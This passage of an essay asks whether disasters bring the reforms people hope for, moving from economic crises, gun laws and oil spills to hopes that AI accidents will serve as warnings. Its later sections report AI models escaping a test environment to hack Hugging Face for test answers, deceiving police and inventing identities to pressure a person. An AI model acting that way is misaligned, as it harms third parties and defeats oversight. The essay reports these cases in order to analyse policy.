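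Earlier reform also does not necessarily leave people better off. In this example, the two groups together lose about a tenth more to inflation in the crisis than without it, because each year of waiting hurts more. Drazen and Grilli show that a crisis can also leave people better off. In their model, indexation, which protects people from inflation by raising wages and other payments along with prices, delays reform but has no effect on expected welfare, presumably because people suffer less each year but for longer.

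Two assumptions limit what a revolutionary party could learn from this model. First, both groups already want inflation to end and disagree only about who should pay, whereas the German Communists and the Nazis wanted opposite things. Second, Alesina and Drazen treat the groups as "infinitely-lived". The loser pays higher taxes but survives, so neither group can win by destroying the other.

Their historical examples are less comforting than the equation, because reform usually came when one side became politically dominant, and the weaker side often bore more of the burden. In France in 1926 and in Italy in 1922–24, during Mussolini's first years in office, the right consolidated its power and most of the burden fell on the working class. An Italian socialist who had expected the crisis to end the deadlock would have been right, but his own side lost. Israel's successful programme of July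 1985 differed from earlier failures mainly in placing a heavier burden on labour.

### What happened to reform after real crises

Some tests support the theory. In *Who Adjusts and When?*, Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) found, in a large sample of countries, that governments were more likely to reduce large deficits and inflation during crises. They were also more likely to do so when they had just taken office, held a large majority or faced few constraints. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Crisis* (2012) compared post-communist countries, most of which had severe economic crises in the 1990s, and found that deeper crises were followed by faster reform and growth.

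Both results are weaker than they look. Only a country with high inflation can end it, and extreme inflation tends to fall somewhat whatever the government does. In the post-communist countries, the economic crises coincided with the fall of the old rulers, which could itself explain the reforms.

In *Do economic crises lead to policy reform?*, Campos and Nugent suspect that political upheaval generally matters more than economic crises. They describe a 2001 study by Drazen and William Easterly, covering more than 150 countries, which found only mixed support for the theory that crises lead to reform. More reform followed extremely high inflation and very large gaps between official and black-market exchange rates, but not large budget deficits, large trade and payments deficits, or shrinking incomes.

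In *Crises, What Crises?*, Campos, Hsiao and Nugent (2006) studied trade and labour-market reform in about 100 countries between 1960 and 2000. Economic crises mostly had weak effects on reform or slowed it down. Political crises often led to freer trade but frequently held back changes to labour law. They concluded that political crises and institutions were the more important influence on both kinds of reform. They think a political crisis breaks up the coalitions that were blocking change. If so, the outcome depends on which coalition forms next, and a forecast based only on how bad things will get leaves that out.

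Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues (2021) report the most discouraging results in *Policies in Hard Times*. They combined records of banking, inflation and debt crises in 70 countries with seven measures, each scored from 0 to 1, of how far each country had freed its markets between 1973 and 2006. They then compared how these scores changed in countries during the five years from the start of a crisis with how they changed in other countries over the same period.

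Across all countries, four of the seven measures did not change significantly. Openness to payments for trade fell by 0.040, banking reform by 0.036 and the free movement of capital by 0.050, which are drops of 6% to 9% from the average level. Autocracies accounted for most of the decline, and their score for the free movement of capital fell by 0.080. In democracies, none of the seven changes was statistically significant. Crises may still have some effect there, but the margins of error suggest that any improvement was no larger than about 0.04 on any measure.

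Gokmen and colleagues think autocrats who fear losing power after a crisis protect the business interests that keep them there. In surveys and records of unrest, protests, hostility to markets and the chance of regime change all rose after crises in autocracies, which fits this account. But market liberalisation is only one kind of reform. A government that restricts capital movement after a banking collapse may be responding sensibly, and someone who wants tighter control of banks could count that as a success.

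Whether a crisis brings reform therefore depends partly on which reform the researcher means. Extreme inflation does seem to make governments more willing to end inflation. There is much less reason to expect a crisis to help with something it does not directly concern, as when a party expects a bank failure to bring about socialism.

### War, plague and inequality

The historian Walter Scheidel argued in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that over thousands of years, large reductions in economic inequality nearly always resulted from one of four violent shocks: wars that mobilised whole societies, revolutions that transformed them, the collapse of states, and deadly epidemics.

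His evidence includes Japan, where the richest 1%'s share of reported income fell from about 20% in 1938 to about 6% in 1945, after wartime controls, taxes, inflation and bombing had destroyed much of what they owned. He also cites the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population in the mid-fourteenth century. Landowners then had to compete for workers, and the real wages of English labourers roughly doubled over the next hundred years.

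Even if Scheidel is right that large reductions in inequality nearly always required a catastrophe, people who want equality should not expect a catastrophe to produce it. Most catastrophes could still have left inequality much as it was. Scheidel himself argues that most wars did not reduce it, because they did not mobilise whole populations. To estimate Δ, a group needs to know how often catastrophes lead to equality, which it cannot learn by looking only at cases where inequality fell.

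The effect of plague depended on who had power. English landowners tried to hold wages down by law in 1351 and eventually failed. In much of eastern Europe, lords later forced peasants into serfdom, although labour was scarce there too. The economic historian Guido Alfani found that the Black Death reduced inequality in northern Italy but the plague of around 1630 did not. By then, wealthy families had adopted forms of inheritance that kept their estates together when many heirs died.

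Critics also point to reductions in inequality without a catastrophe, such as those in much of Latin America in the early 2000s. Scheidel replies that these were small and may not last. That is a fair answer to someone who wants a transformation, but a modest peaceful improvement may still be better than a large one that comes with the death of a third of the population. When a state collapses, inequality can fall because the rich lose their property while the poor gain nothing. Scheidel warns people who value equality against wishing for any of these shocks.

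### Who gains when voters are frightened

In democracies, a group that hopes to benefit from a crisis usually has to win votes afterwards. In *Going to Extremes*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) studied 827 parliamentary elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. They found that far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average (for example, from 10% to 13%) in the five years after a systemic banking crisis. The far left gained less. The published version, *Going to extremes* (2016), gives the same figure and reports no similar pattern after ordinary recessions.

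The authors compared banking crises with severe economic collapses that did not involve a banking crisis. These collapses had much weaker political effects, so the hardship of a deep recession does not seem to explain the result by itself. The authors suggest that voters are drawn to a far-right message that blames minorities or foreigners.

The result depends on judgements about which parties count as extreme. The researchers could not classify extremist parties before 1919, so the evidence about the far right begins in that year. But some of their choices, if anything, reduce the difference between left and right. For example, they counted Italy's Five Star Movement, which won about a quarter of the vote in 2013, as far left, although many political scientists would not.

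According to Bruegel's *The predictability of political extremism*, the far right gained most after the crises of the 1920s and 1930s and after 2008, but it also gained after the Scandinavian banking crises of the early 1990s. Germany during the Depression was an extreme case. The Communist Party (KPD) rose from about 11% of the vote in 1928 to 17% in November 1932, but the Nazis rose from under 3% to 33%. A party can therefore be right to expect that a crisis will bring it voters and still end up weaker than its enemies.

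Crises also made it harder for any party to govern. Government majorities shrank, parliaments became more divided, and strikes, riots and demonstrations became more common. This may help explain why Gokmen and colleagues found no burst of reform in democracies.

### What legislatures did after mass shootings

People who want stricter gun laws often hope that a mass shooting will at least move politicians to act. These shootings are a better test than financial crises, because their timing and location have little to do with what state legislatures were already planning. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) studied American shootings from 1989 to 2014 in which at least four people died, at least three of whom were neither relatives nor romantic partners of the attacker. They excluded shootings connected with gangs, drugs or other crimes. They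 compared how legislation changed after shootings in the states where they happened with how it changed in other states.

One study found that a mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced in that state the following year by about 15%, or 2.4 bills in an average state. Of the 20,409 gun bills in the study, only 3,199 became law. Mass shootings received disproportionate attention from legislators, since they caused about 0.13% of gun deaths.

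The researchers found that a shooting roughly doubled the number of laws loosening gun restrictions that Republican-controlled legislatures passed each year. They found no significant effect on laws tightening restrictions, or on gun laws of either kind passed by Democratic-controlled legislatures. Republican majorities thus used the attention to move further in the direction they already favoured.

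The study's analysis of whether laws tightened or loosened gun control uses only 37% of them, because the pairs of coders who read summaries of the laws often disagreed. The study also relies on differences between states, so it would miss a response that all of them shared, such as legislatures across the country tightening their laws after a shooting in Connecticut. A later change in the gun-control movement may also matter. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected better organised campaigners to have specific policies ready, as earlier ones had not.

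Still, the results are strong evidence against assuming that everyone will learn the same lesson from a disaster. After a shooting, a legislator who thinks the killer should not have had a gun will want tighter laws, while one who thinks an armed bystander would have stopped him will want looser ones. More deaths may make both more determined.

### Two oil spills

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland developed the idea in *After Disaster* (1997), where he studied congressional hearings and debates to compare earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In his account, a focusing event is fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and becomes known to the public and to policymakers at about the same time. It gives groups that want change an opportunity, but they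 have to use it. Scientists and engineers pressed Congress for earthquake research and safer buildings, while no comparable group took up hurricanes, although they did enormous damage.

The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had been trying for more than a decade to agree on a law about liability for oil spills. In August 1990 it passed one that made shipowners liable for larger sums and required new tankers to have double hulls. The spill had made it embarrassing for legislators to keep arguing. Their long disagreement is close to the stalemate in Alesina and Drazen's model.

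In April 2010 an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig killed eleven workers, and the well leaked more than ten times as much oil into the Gulf of Mexico as the *Exxon Valdez* had spilled in Alaska in 1989. The House of Representatives passed a bill that July to tighten the rules on drilling and remove the limit on how much companies had to pay for damage. The Senate never voted on it, and in November the Republicans won control of the House. Congress later passed a law that sent most of the fines to the Gulf states, but it did not pass a major new safety law.

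The second spill did lead the Interior Department to break up the agency that supervised offshore drilling and write stricter rules, some of which a later administration relaxed. Because these changes didn't require Congress, they were easier to make but also easier to undo.

The larger disaster led to the smaller change in the law. One likely reason is that the Gulf states depended on drilling for jobs, and their senators were fighting a temporary ban on it while the oil was still leaking. Another is that the legislators of 1989 had years of drafts and failed compromises to work from. Two cases are too few to tell which reason mattered more.

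### How long dictatorships last

A forecast that a dictatorship will soon collapse can be checked against the record of other dictatorships. In 2014, Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz published a list of the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime as the group in power and its rules for choosing leaders, so a regime can outlast a dictator. Fewer than half of the leadership changes in these countries brought down the regime. When a regime did fall, another autocracy replaced it slightly more than half the time.

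In earlier work on regimes that had ended by the late 1990s, Geddes found that military governments lasted about nine years on average, regimes built around one man about fifteen, and single-party regimes about twenty-three. These averages somewhat understate how long a new regime is likely to last, because they leave out regimes that were still in power.

Suppose a new military government had the same chance of falling every year and would last nine years on average. It would have about a 21% chance of falling within two years. If democracy followed half the time, the chance of a democracy within two years would be only about 10%. The actual chance of an early fall is higher than 21%, because many regimes fall before they have secured control. But opponents who wait for the collapse give the rulers time to secure control.

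These averages combine very different periods. Transitions to democracy became more common after the Cold War, when the great powers had less reason to keep friendly dictators in office. Regimes built around one man were less likely than military regimes to give way to democracy, and their leaders more often had to be forced out. A group's prospects therefore depend partly on the kind of dictatorship it faces.

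Even a democracy is not always what the forecasters wanted. Remmele expected a workers' revolution. We can learn little from a general record of regime changes about how often such revolutions follow a dictatorship, except that it must be less often than regime change of any kind.

### When harm is likely to help

Of the four conditions the evidence supports, the best supported is that people who want the change, or can at least accept it, have power afterwards. Republican legislatures, autocrats facing a financial crisis and the lords of eastern Europe all responded to a shock in ways that suited them. Campos and Nugent's work suggests that a group without power can sometimes meet this condition if the crisis divides its opponents, but the group then needs a reason to expect the division to help it and not someone else.

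A proposal should also be ready, because attention usually fades before people can write a law and build a coalition for it. The evidence for this is mostly individual cases, and people are more likely to remember a drafted bill if it passed. The proposal need not fit the disaster. In 1962 Americans learned that the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly in other countries, and Congress soon passed a drug bill that had been struggling. Its best-known provision required companies to prove that new drugs worked, but thalidomide's problem was safety, and American regulators had already refused to approve it.

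A disaster is more likely to bring the change people expect if they agree on its cause. Nobody seriously disputed that oil had escaped from a damaged tanker, and a stronger hull was an obvious remedy. The causes of a banking crisis are much harder to see, which makes it easier for a party to blame foreigners. But agreement may be hard to reach when a group hopes for the most change, because a group that wants to change a whole society has to persuade people that the whole society caused the disaster.

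The people who want the change also have to survive and remain free to organise. Higher wages after the Black Death, for example, went only to the labourers who had survived it. Researchers who study laws and elections can usually take survival and freedom to organise for granted, since a senator who loses a vote can try again next year. Under a dictatorship, these may be the most important conditions.

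If the four conditions were independent and all necessary, and each had an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all of them would be about 41%. That figure is still not Δ, because the change might have come without the disaster. Having a bill ready, persuading people of the cause of a problem and keeping an organisation going also improve the chance of reform in ordinary times. A group can do all of these things while trying to prevent the disaster.

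## AI accidents as hoped-for warnings

Some people who fear that AI could destroy humanity hope that a smaller disaster will come first. They call this a warning shot, meaning an AI accident or misuse that shows people a larger danger. It would be a focusing event for AI, and they hope it would persuade people to support rules after years of argument have failed to.

The hope has a reasonable basis. Politicians find it hard to restrict a profitable technology because of what it might do years from now. After an accident, campaigners can ask them to respond to a failure that everyone has seen. Worried people also learn that others are worried, so they no longer have to raise an odd subject alone. And warnings may be more likely than early writers on AI risk assumed. Companies retrain and replace their models often, and a model can be very good at one task and poor at another, so a model might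 try something dangerous and fail before any model could succeed.

Three writers on AI safety say they often encounter the hope that an AI accident will serve as a warning. One, who founded an American group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, wrote that she could not count how many times people on her own side had told her they just had to hope for warning shots. Another wrote in 2026 that many people had told him the same. The third thought that many effective altruists, members of a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, were building their AI strategy around such an event. All three were arguing against the hope, and none named anyone who held it. Their reports are good evidence that some people hold it, but not of how many do or how it affects their actions.

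### Why a disaster might not warn anyone

The campaigner thinks the hope is callous as well as mistaken. She imagines an AI system that controls machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients to minimise suffering and expense. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have lost interest, and some of the rest are debating whether doctors should have kept those patients alive.

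In her view, an event works as a warning only for people who already believe that such an event would show AI to be dangerous, who recognise it quickly, and who know what to do next. ChatGPT's release was such a warning for her. She knew enough linguistics and computer science to be shocked that a computer could hold a conversation, and within months she had left her field and started her group. Because ChatGPT's release was a product launch, her example also suggests that people can learn that AI is dangerous without anyone dying.

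In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In an online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, they write that any warning would have to come from a much weaker system, because a superintelligence would leave no survivors to heed one. They add that people could learn the wrong lesson from such a warning. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

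Yudkowsky and Soares also point to COVID-19. Some experts had worried for years about research that makes viruses more dangerous. The pandemic killed millions of people, and scientists disagreed about whether it started with a laboratory leak, yet such research was still largely unrestricted worldwide in August 2025. Their other example, the invasion of Iraq, is more encouraging to anyone who hopes for a warning. American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to justify invading, although Iraq had little to do with them. Politicians who already wanted to stop superintelligence could similarly use a minor AI disaster. Both examples fit the evidence from gun laws and banking crises that the people in power after a shock tend to do what they already wanted.

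Other supporters of a halt to AI development say a successful warning would have to come early enough for people to respond, be visceral and sudden, and be unexpected enough to change minds. People would also have to blame AI, turn against its further development, and have a suitable policy ready. A pandemic could fail several of these tests, since investigators might never establish that AI had helped to cause it, and doctors would probably use AI to fight it. Cyberattacks may be more effective warnings if they disrupt ordinary life. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of an American fuel pipeline company. The company shut the pipeline down, and drivers queued for petrol. The attack did no physical damage, but it made a stronger impression than more sophisticated attacks that had cut off electricity in Ukraine for a few hours.

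These conditions are plausible, but the people who proposed them drew them from a handful of cases and have not tested them on a large set of past disasters. They also want governments to act now, which gives them a motive to doubt that waiting will work. One researcher who shares their doubts guessed that a warning shot in 2023 would have had an 85% chance of changing little, a 12% chance of making the situation much worse and a 3% chance of making it much better. He called the figures very unreliable. His guesses would make Δ in the decision rule negative.

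Another proposal is to prepare for warnings without wishing for them. Researchers could draft policies and agree in advance on what would count as evidence of danger and how to respond. This is sensible, but under the decision rule, a movement that is better prepared to use an accident gains more from one and so has less reason to prevent it. The problem disappears if the preparations help just as much without an accident. A well-drafted law might do so, unlike a press statement written for the aftermath.

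### The climber who is certain to fall

Anyone who hopes for a warning thinks that an early accident would be better than a late one. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne use this idea to argue against safety work. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher. If she falls now, she will break a few bones, but a fall from higher up could kill her. They conclude that it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

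Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we do safety work than if we don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't do it.

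It follows that people should not do AI safety work. The paper presents this as a puzzle, since the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion looks absurd. It does not apply the reasoning to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for instance, does not make them more dangerous over time.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss three kinds of reply. Optimists argue that failure isn't certain, because safety could improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety takes very fine control, which destruction doesn't require. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched, chance would sometimes put danger ahead, and the later that happened, the more damage it would do.

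Others accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. The paper does not object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as antiviral drugs, but questions whether any would contain a very powerful system. It acknowledges that some measures have both effects: handles fixed to the rock would let the climber go higher and also give her something to grab as she fell, so she might be better off with them.

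The remaining reply is that the first failure isn't the only one that matters. The paper illustrates this with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If nobody can save the town or the city, saving the village means that the first successful attack hits the town and kills more people, but it is still right to save the village. The paper responds that the AI case is less certain, because an attack on the village might prompt the town to protect itself. It also suggests that AI that seems safe will attract more investment and become dangerous sooner.

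The conclusion depends heavily on the first premise. Suppose that safety work delays failure until it is ten times worse. If failure is certain either way, the work multiplies the harm by ten. But if the work lowers the chance of failure from certainty to p, the expected harm goes from 1 to 10p, where 1 is the harm of the earlier failure. The work then reduces expected harm whenever p is below one in ten. If delay made failure 100 times worse, p would have to be below one in 100. Counting whatever good AI does in the meantime would raise these thresholds.

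Unlike the climber's fall, which also ends her climb, an AI accident need not end AI development. The table below uses invented figures to show how much this matters. A failure in the first year does one unit of damage, and the damage from a new failure doubles with each year of progress. After ten years the danger passes, because people have either learned to control AI or stopped developing it.

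| Chance of failure each year | Chance of at least one failure in ten years | Expected damage if the first failure ends development | Expected damage if development continues regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 | 512 |
| 20% | 89% | 36 | 205 |
| 10% | 65% | 45 | 102 |
| 5% | 40% | 34 | 51 |
| 1% | 10% | 9 | 10 |

If the first failure ends development for good, the philosophers have a point. Cutting the yearly risk from 50% to 10% makes the expected damage nine times larger, because the failure tends to come later, when it does far more harm. Safety work would have to bring the risk down to about 0.5% a year before it led to less expected damage than carelessness. If development continues even after failures, halving the risk halves the expected damage, and their second premise is false.

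Cappelen and colleagues compare AI development to a climb. To people who hope to learn from failures, they reply that what is true of one climb is true of every later one. This reply works if each failure sends AI back to the ground. But if companies keep their models, chips and knowledge after an accident, the next climb starts near the height of the last. The case against safety work therefore depends on the hastening expectation that a small accident would stop AI development or at least set it back a long way.

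### Using accidents to win a ban

Two of the same philosophers, with a different co-author, describe how an accident might do that. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, sorts the ways humanity might survive AI into four. Science may fail to produce extremely powerful systems, governments may ban them, the systems' goals may turn out to be compatible with human survival, or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. They call the ban a "cultural plateau". It would have to last for thousands of years, and countries and companies racing each other would have strong reasons to break it. They suggest that people who put their hopes in a ban should use AI accidents to win support for one. They also argue that preventing accidents could make a ban less likely.

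Because the stakes are so high, even a tiny change in the chance of survival can determine what the decision rule recommends. An accident might kill 10,000 people, while extinction would kill about eight billion. If only lives count, the accident would be worth accepting if it raised the chance of survival by more than one in 800,000. If it instead lowered that chance by the same amount, perhaps by leading governments to race for better AI defences, the case for preventing it would double. Nobody can estimate an accident's effect that precisely. For someone who reasons this way, nearly everything depends on whether Δ is positive or negative, and the evidence from past crises does not settle that.

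Two other philosophers, Sterri and Skjelbred, replied in *Automation and Its Discontents*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. They doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They also doubt that doing so would lead to a ban. If an AI system kills a few people, companies can blame a fault that engineers will fix, and after a near-extinction it may be too late to act. The most dangerous systems might behave well until they are powerful enough to take over, in which case there would be no warning.

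Sterri and Skjelbred then propose a hastening strategy of their own. They expect rapid automation to put many people out of work, and think that angry workers in many countries could force governments to ban advanced AI research. Slow automation would give workers time to find other jobs and governments time to calm them with concessions. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," Sterri and Skjelbred write. In the short run, therefore, AI safety supporters might have reason to favour faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income, which others hope job losses will bring about.

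This is close to the reasoning that Vodovozov attributed to Lenin during the famine, though the paper is much franker about the risks. It acknowledges that mass unemployment could produce an authoritarian backlash, make war more likely and give more skilled people a motive to misuse AI. It justifies the harm partly by noting that society generally allows firms to replace workers with machines. But society allows this because automation is supposed to benefit nearly everyone in the end, whereas the plan aims to stop the technology before most of those benefits arrive. The paper also recognises that a movement that had done nothing to prevent job losses would struggle to lead the people who lost their jobs. It therefore proposes that some supporters speed up automation while others organise the workers, and it concedes that the plan might defeat itself if it became public.

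In their published response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they never proposed causing accidents. They want people to work very hard for a ban once an accident has happened, and to put extra resources into turning accidents into policy. They also deny that this amounts to allowing accidents in the morally relevant sense, even if it makes accidents more likely. That defence is stronger if the extra resources don't come from accident prevention. If a laboratory moves ten engineers from preventing accidents to planning how to exploit them, it resists accidents less because it expects to gain from them, whether or not anyone calls this allowing them.

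They also have good objections to the automation plan. They know of no case where labour unrest led to a permanent ban on automation across a whole field. The Luddites failed, and their closest example of success is a New Jersey law that still stops drivers from pumping their own petrol. Unemployed Americans have little influence over AI policy in China. The more an economy relies on AI, the harder AI becomes to give up, so rapid automation could make a ban harder to achieve while increasing support for it.

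### The attack on Hugging Face

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed accidents of roughly the kind that people had hoped would serve as warnings. The best known involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and other tools. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its computers. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had done it during an internal test of their hacking ability, for which OpenAI had relaxed their usual safeguards. The models had escaped the test environment, gone online and attacked Hugging Face to find answers to the test. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that they "were told to hack" but not to break into another company.

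The attack came early enough for people to respond, and OpenAI's admission left no doubt that its models had done it. In other respects it was a poor warning, because nobody died, nothing most people rely on stopped working, and the attack was not wholly unexpected. According to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Hugging Face said it matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting.

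People also disagreed about what had gone wrong. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objected to talk of "rogue" AI. She thought people were mistaking badly designed rewards for autonomy, when the system was doing the task OpenAI had given it. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that calling the AI "rogue" let OpenAI blame the model for the company's own failed experiment. The incident can still be alarming if these critics are right, because AI safety researchers also fear systems that do serious damage while pursuing badly specified goals. But someone who blames careless engineering will want better engineering rather than a ban on more powerful AI.

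Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the company that was attacked, said the attack showed that AI safety needed openness and broad access to AI for defenders. Safeguards on leading American models had kept his company from using them to analyse the attack, so it had turned to a Chinese model that it could run itself. OODA Loop's *Nvidia, SpaceX, Microsoft launch AI safety initiative as OpenAI cyberattack fallout continues* reports that technology companies soon started a safety project focused on open models, which anyone can download. According to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*, Delangue wanted companies to be required to report such attacks publicly, but did not endorse a bill that would let the government throttle or shut down an AI system that had escaped control. Bolt (2026) reports in *Even After an AI Cyberattack*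 that by mid-September Delangue was saying existing computer-crime laws were probably sufficient.

### What followed, and how much the attack caused

Political activity followed almost immediately. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced a bill requiring developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for control over the speed of AI development. Bills and letters usually take weeks to prepare, so both may have been under way before the attack. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78*, which covered the attack and the letter, also covered protests against data centres across the United States in July. The protests gave politicians another reason to pay attention to AI that month.

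An accident can help a proposal that already exists, such as the FRONTIER Act, which two members of the US House introduced that summer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes it as essentially a national version of laws in California and New York, with requirements for safety plans and incident reports. It would also permanently stop states from enforcing their own rules in this area. People who wanted stricter rules might gain a national law but lose the chance of a stronger one in California.

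In the second week of September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and dropped its opposition to four California bills. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of them, creating the first state system for independent audits of AI. Dario Amodei, head of the rival AI company Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a commentary on that week, traces all of this to the attack on Hugging Face.

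That claim is too strong. According to the commentary itself, the Senate sponsors of another bill cited Anthropic's disclosure that its models had helped with weapons research, and Amodei named the attack as only one of two developments that had changed his mind. California legislators normally introduce bills by February, so the attack probably did not inspire the bills Newsom signed, but it may have helped them pass by changing OpenAI's position.

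The commentary is more persuasive when it argues that the remedies fit the accident badly. Audits and outside evaluators would not directly fix the test environment that the models escaped from, though an outside evaluator might well notice a badly isolated test. Large companies can also afford the paperwork more easily than small ones, so some of the new rules might protect the companies that had the accidents. But that does not prove that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the rules for this reason.

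Amodei's response is the best evidence that the attack worked as a warning. Before the attack, he wrote that much stronger action would depend on clearer evidence of imminent, concrete danger. Afterwards, he named it as part of what persuaded him that the industry should slow down. Because he had said in advance what would change his mind, he is less likely to have invented the reason later. But his company would benefit if its competitors slowed down too, and he promised outside scrutiny rather than a halt.

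OpenAI's decisions about its own models also have a fairly clear cause, though not the July attack alone. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that on 25 September OpenAI said its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. The next day the company announced that it was pausing the training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns about unauthorised behaviour. These steps were temporary responses to particular problems the company had found, and OpenAI could reverse them without asking anyone.

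On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. The attack and the disclosures that followed probably increased the pressure for some agreement. But an administration that wanted to avoid binding rules could use the accord to show that it had acted, which may have made a stronger law less likely.

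The disclosures continued in October, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). On 9 October, Anthropic reported that one of its models had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. On 23 October, the company said that another model had invented identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious software during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Both incidents had happened that summer. Companies were reviewing their records more closely after July, so some of the apparent increase in accidents may be an increase in reporting.

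Dempsey wrote in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* (21 October) that the incidents had set off a "policy and regulatory whirlwind" of lawsuits and investigations. He cites one account that put the number of incidents in the tens of thousands. So many reports could keep the subject in the news or lead people to regard such accidents as normal. In late July, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* had complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that European law had required OpenAI to report the July attack but might not cover future incidents.

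The attack probably sped up some decisions, especially by people who were already worried or already had a proposal. Many people who hope for warnings want a ban on more powerful AI, but none of the measures described here imposes one. It is impossible to say how many of these measures would have been adopted anyway, since no comparable country went through the same months without the attack. The attack also killed nobody, so it doesn't show how governments would react to an accident that killed thousands.

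### Whether the hope made anyone do less

The hope that an AI accident will serve as a warning is fairly well documented, but there is no good evidence that anyone who held it did less to prevent accidents. The writers who complain about it describe conversations. They do not identify a researcher who abandoned a project or a campaigner who stopped lobbying because they expected a disaster to achieve the same result.

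Nothing in the accounts of the July attack suggests that it happened because someone hoped for a warning. OpenAI relaxed its models' safeguards to test how well they could hack, and failed to isolate them properly. Overconfidence and haste are enough to explain that failure, and the company had much to lose from an accident.

Amodei's earlier position comes closer to under-resistance, because he put off supporting much stronger rules until he had better evidence. But waiting for evidence of a danger is different from expecting the danger to help. He could have held the same position while hoping the evidence never came, and he also had a commercial reason to avoid early restrictions.

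Sterri and Skjelbred give the clearest advice to resist less, saying openly that their strategy depends on hastening automation or at least allowing it. But their work is a philosophy paper, and there is no sign that a campaign group has adopted the plan. As they realise, a group that did might keep it secret, so the lack of public examples is weaker evidence that no group has adopted it than it would be for an ordinary policy.

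Researchers could get better evidence by surveying people who work on AI safety about how likely they think a useful warning is, then recording how they divide their time over the next two years between preventing accidents, preparing to respond to them and other work. If those who expected a warning spent less time on prevention, the researchers would still have to check whether they had simply chosen the work they were best at. Campaigners and policy specialists, for example, would spend more time than engineers preparing for political opportunities, whatever they expected.

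Someone who hopes to use an accident as a warning also has a practical reason to try to prevent it. After a disaster, people will ask what those who saw it coming did about it. Campaigners will have a good answer if they spent the previous years trying to stop it rather than waiting for it.
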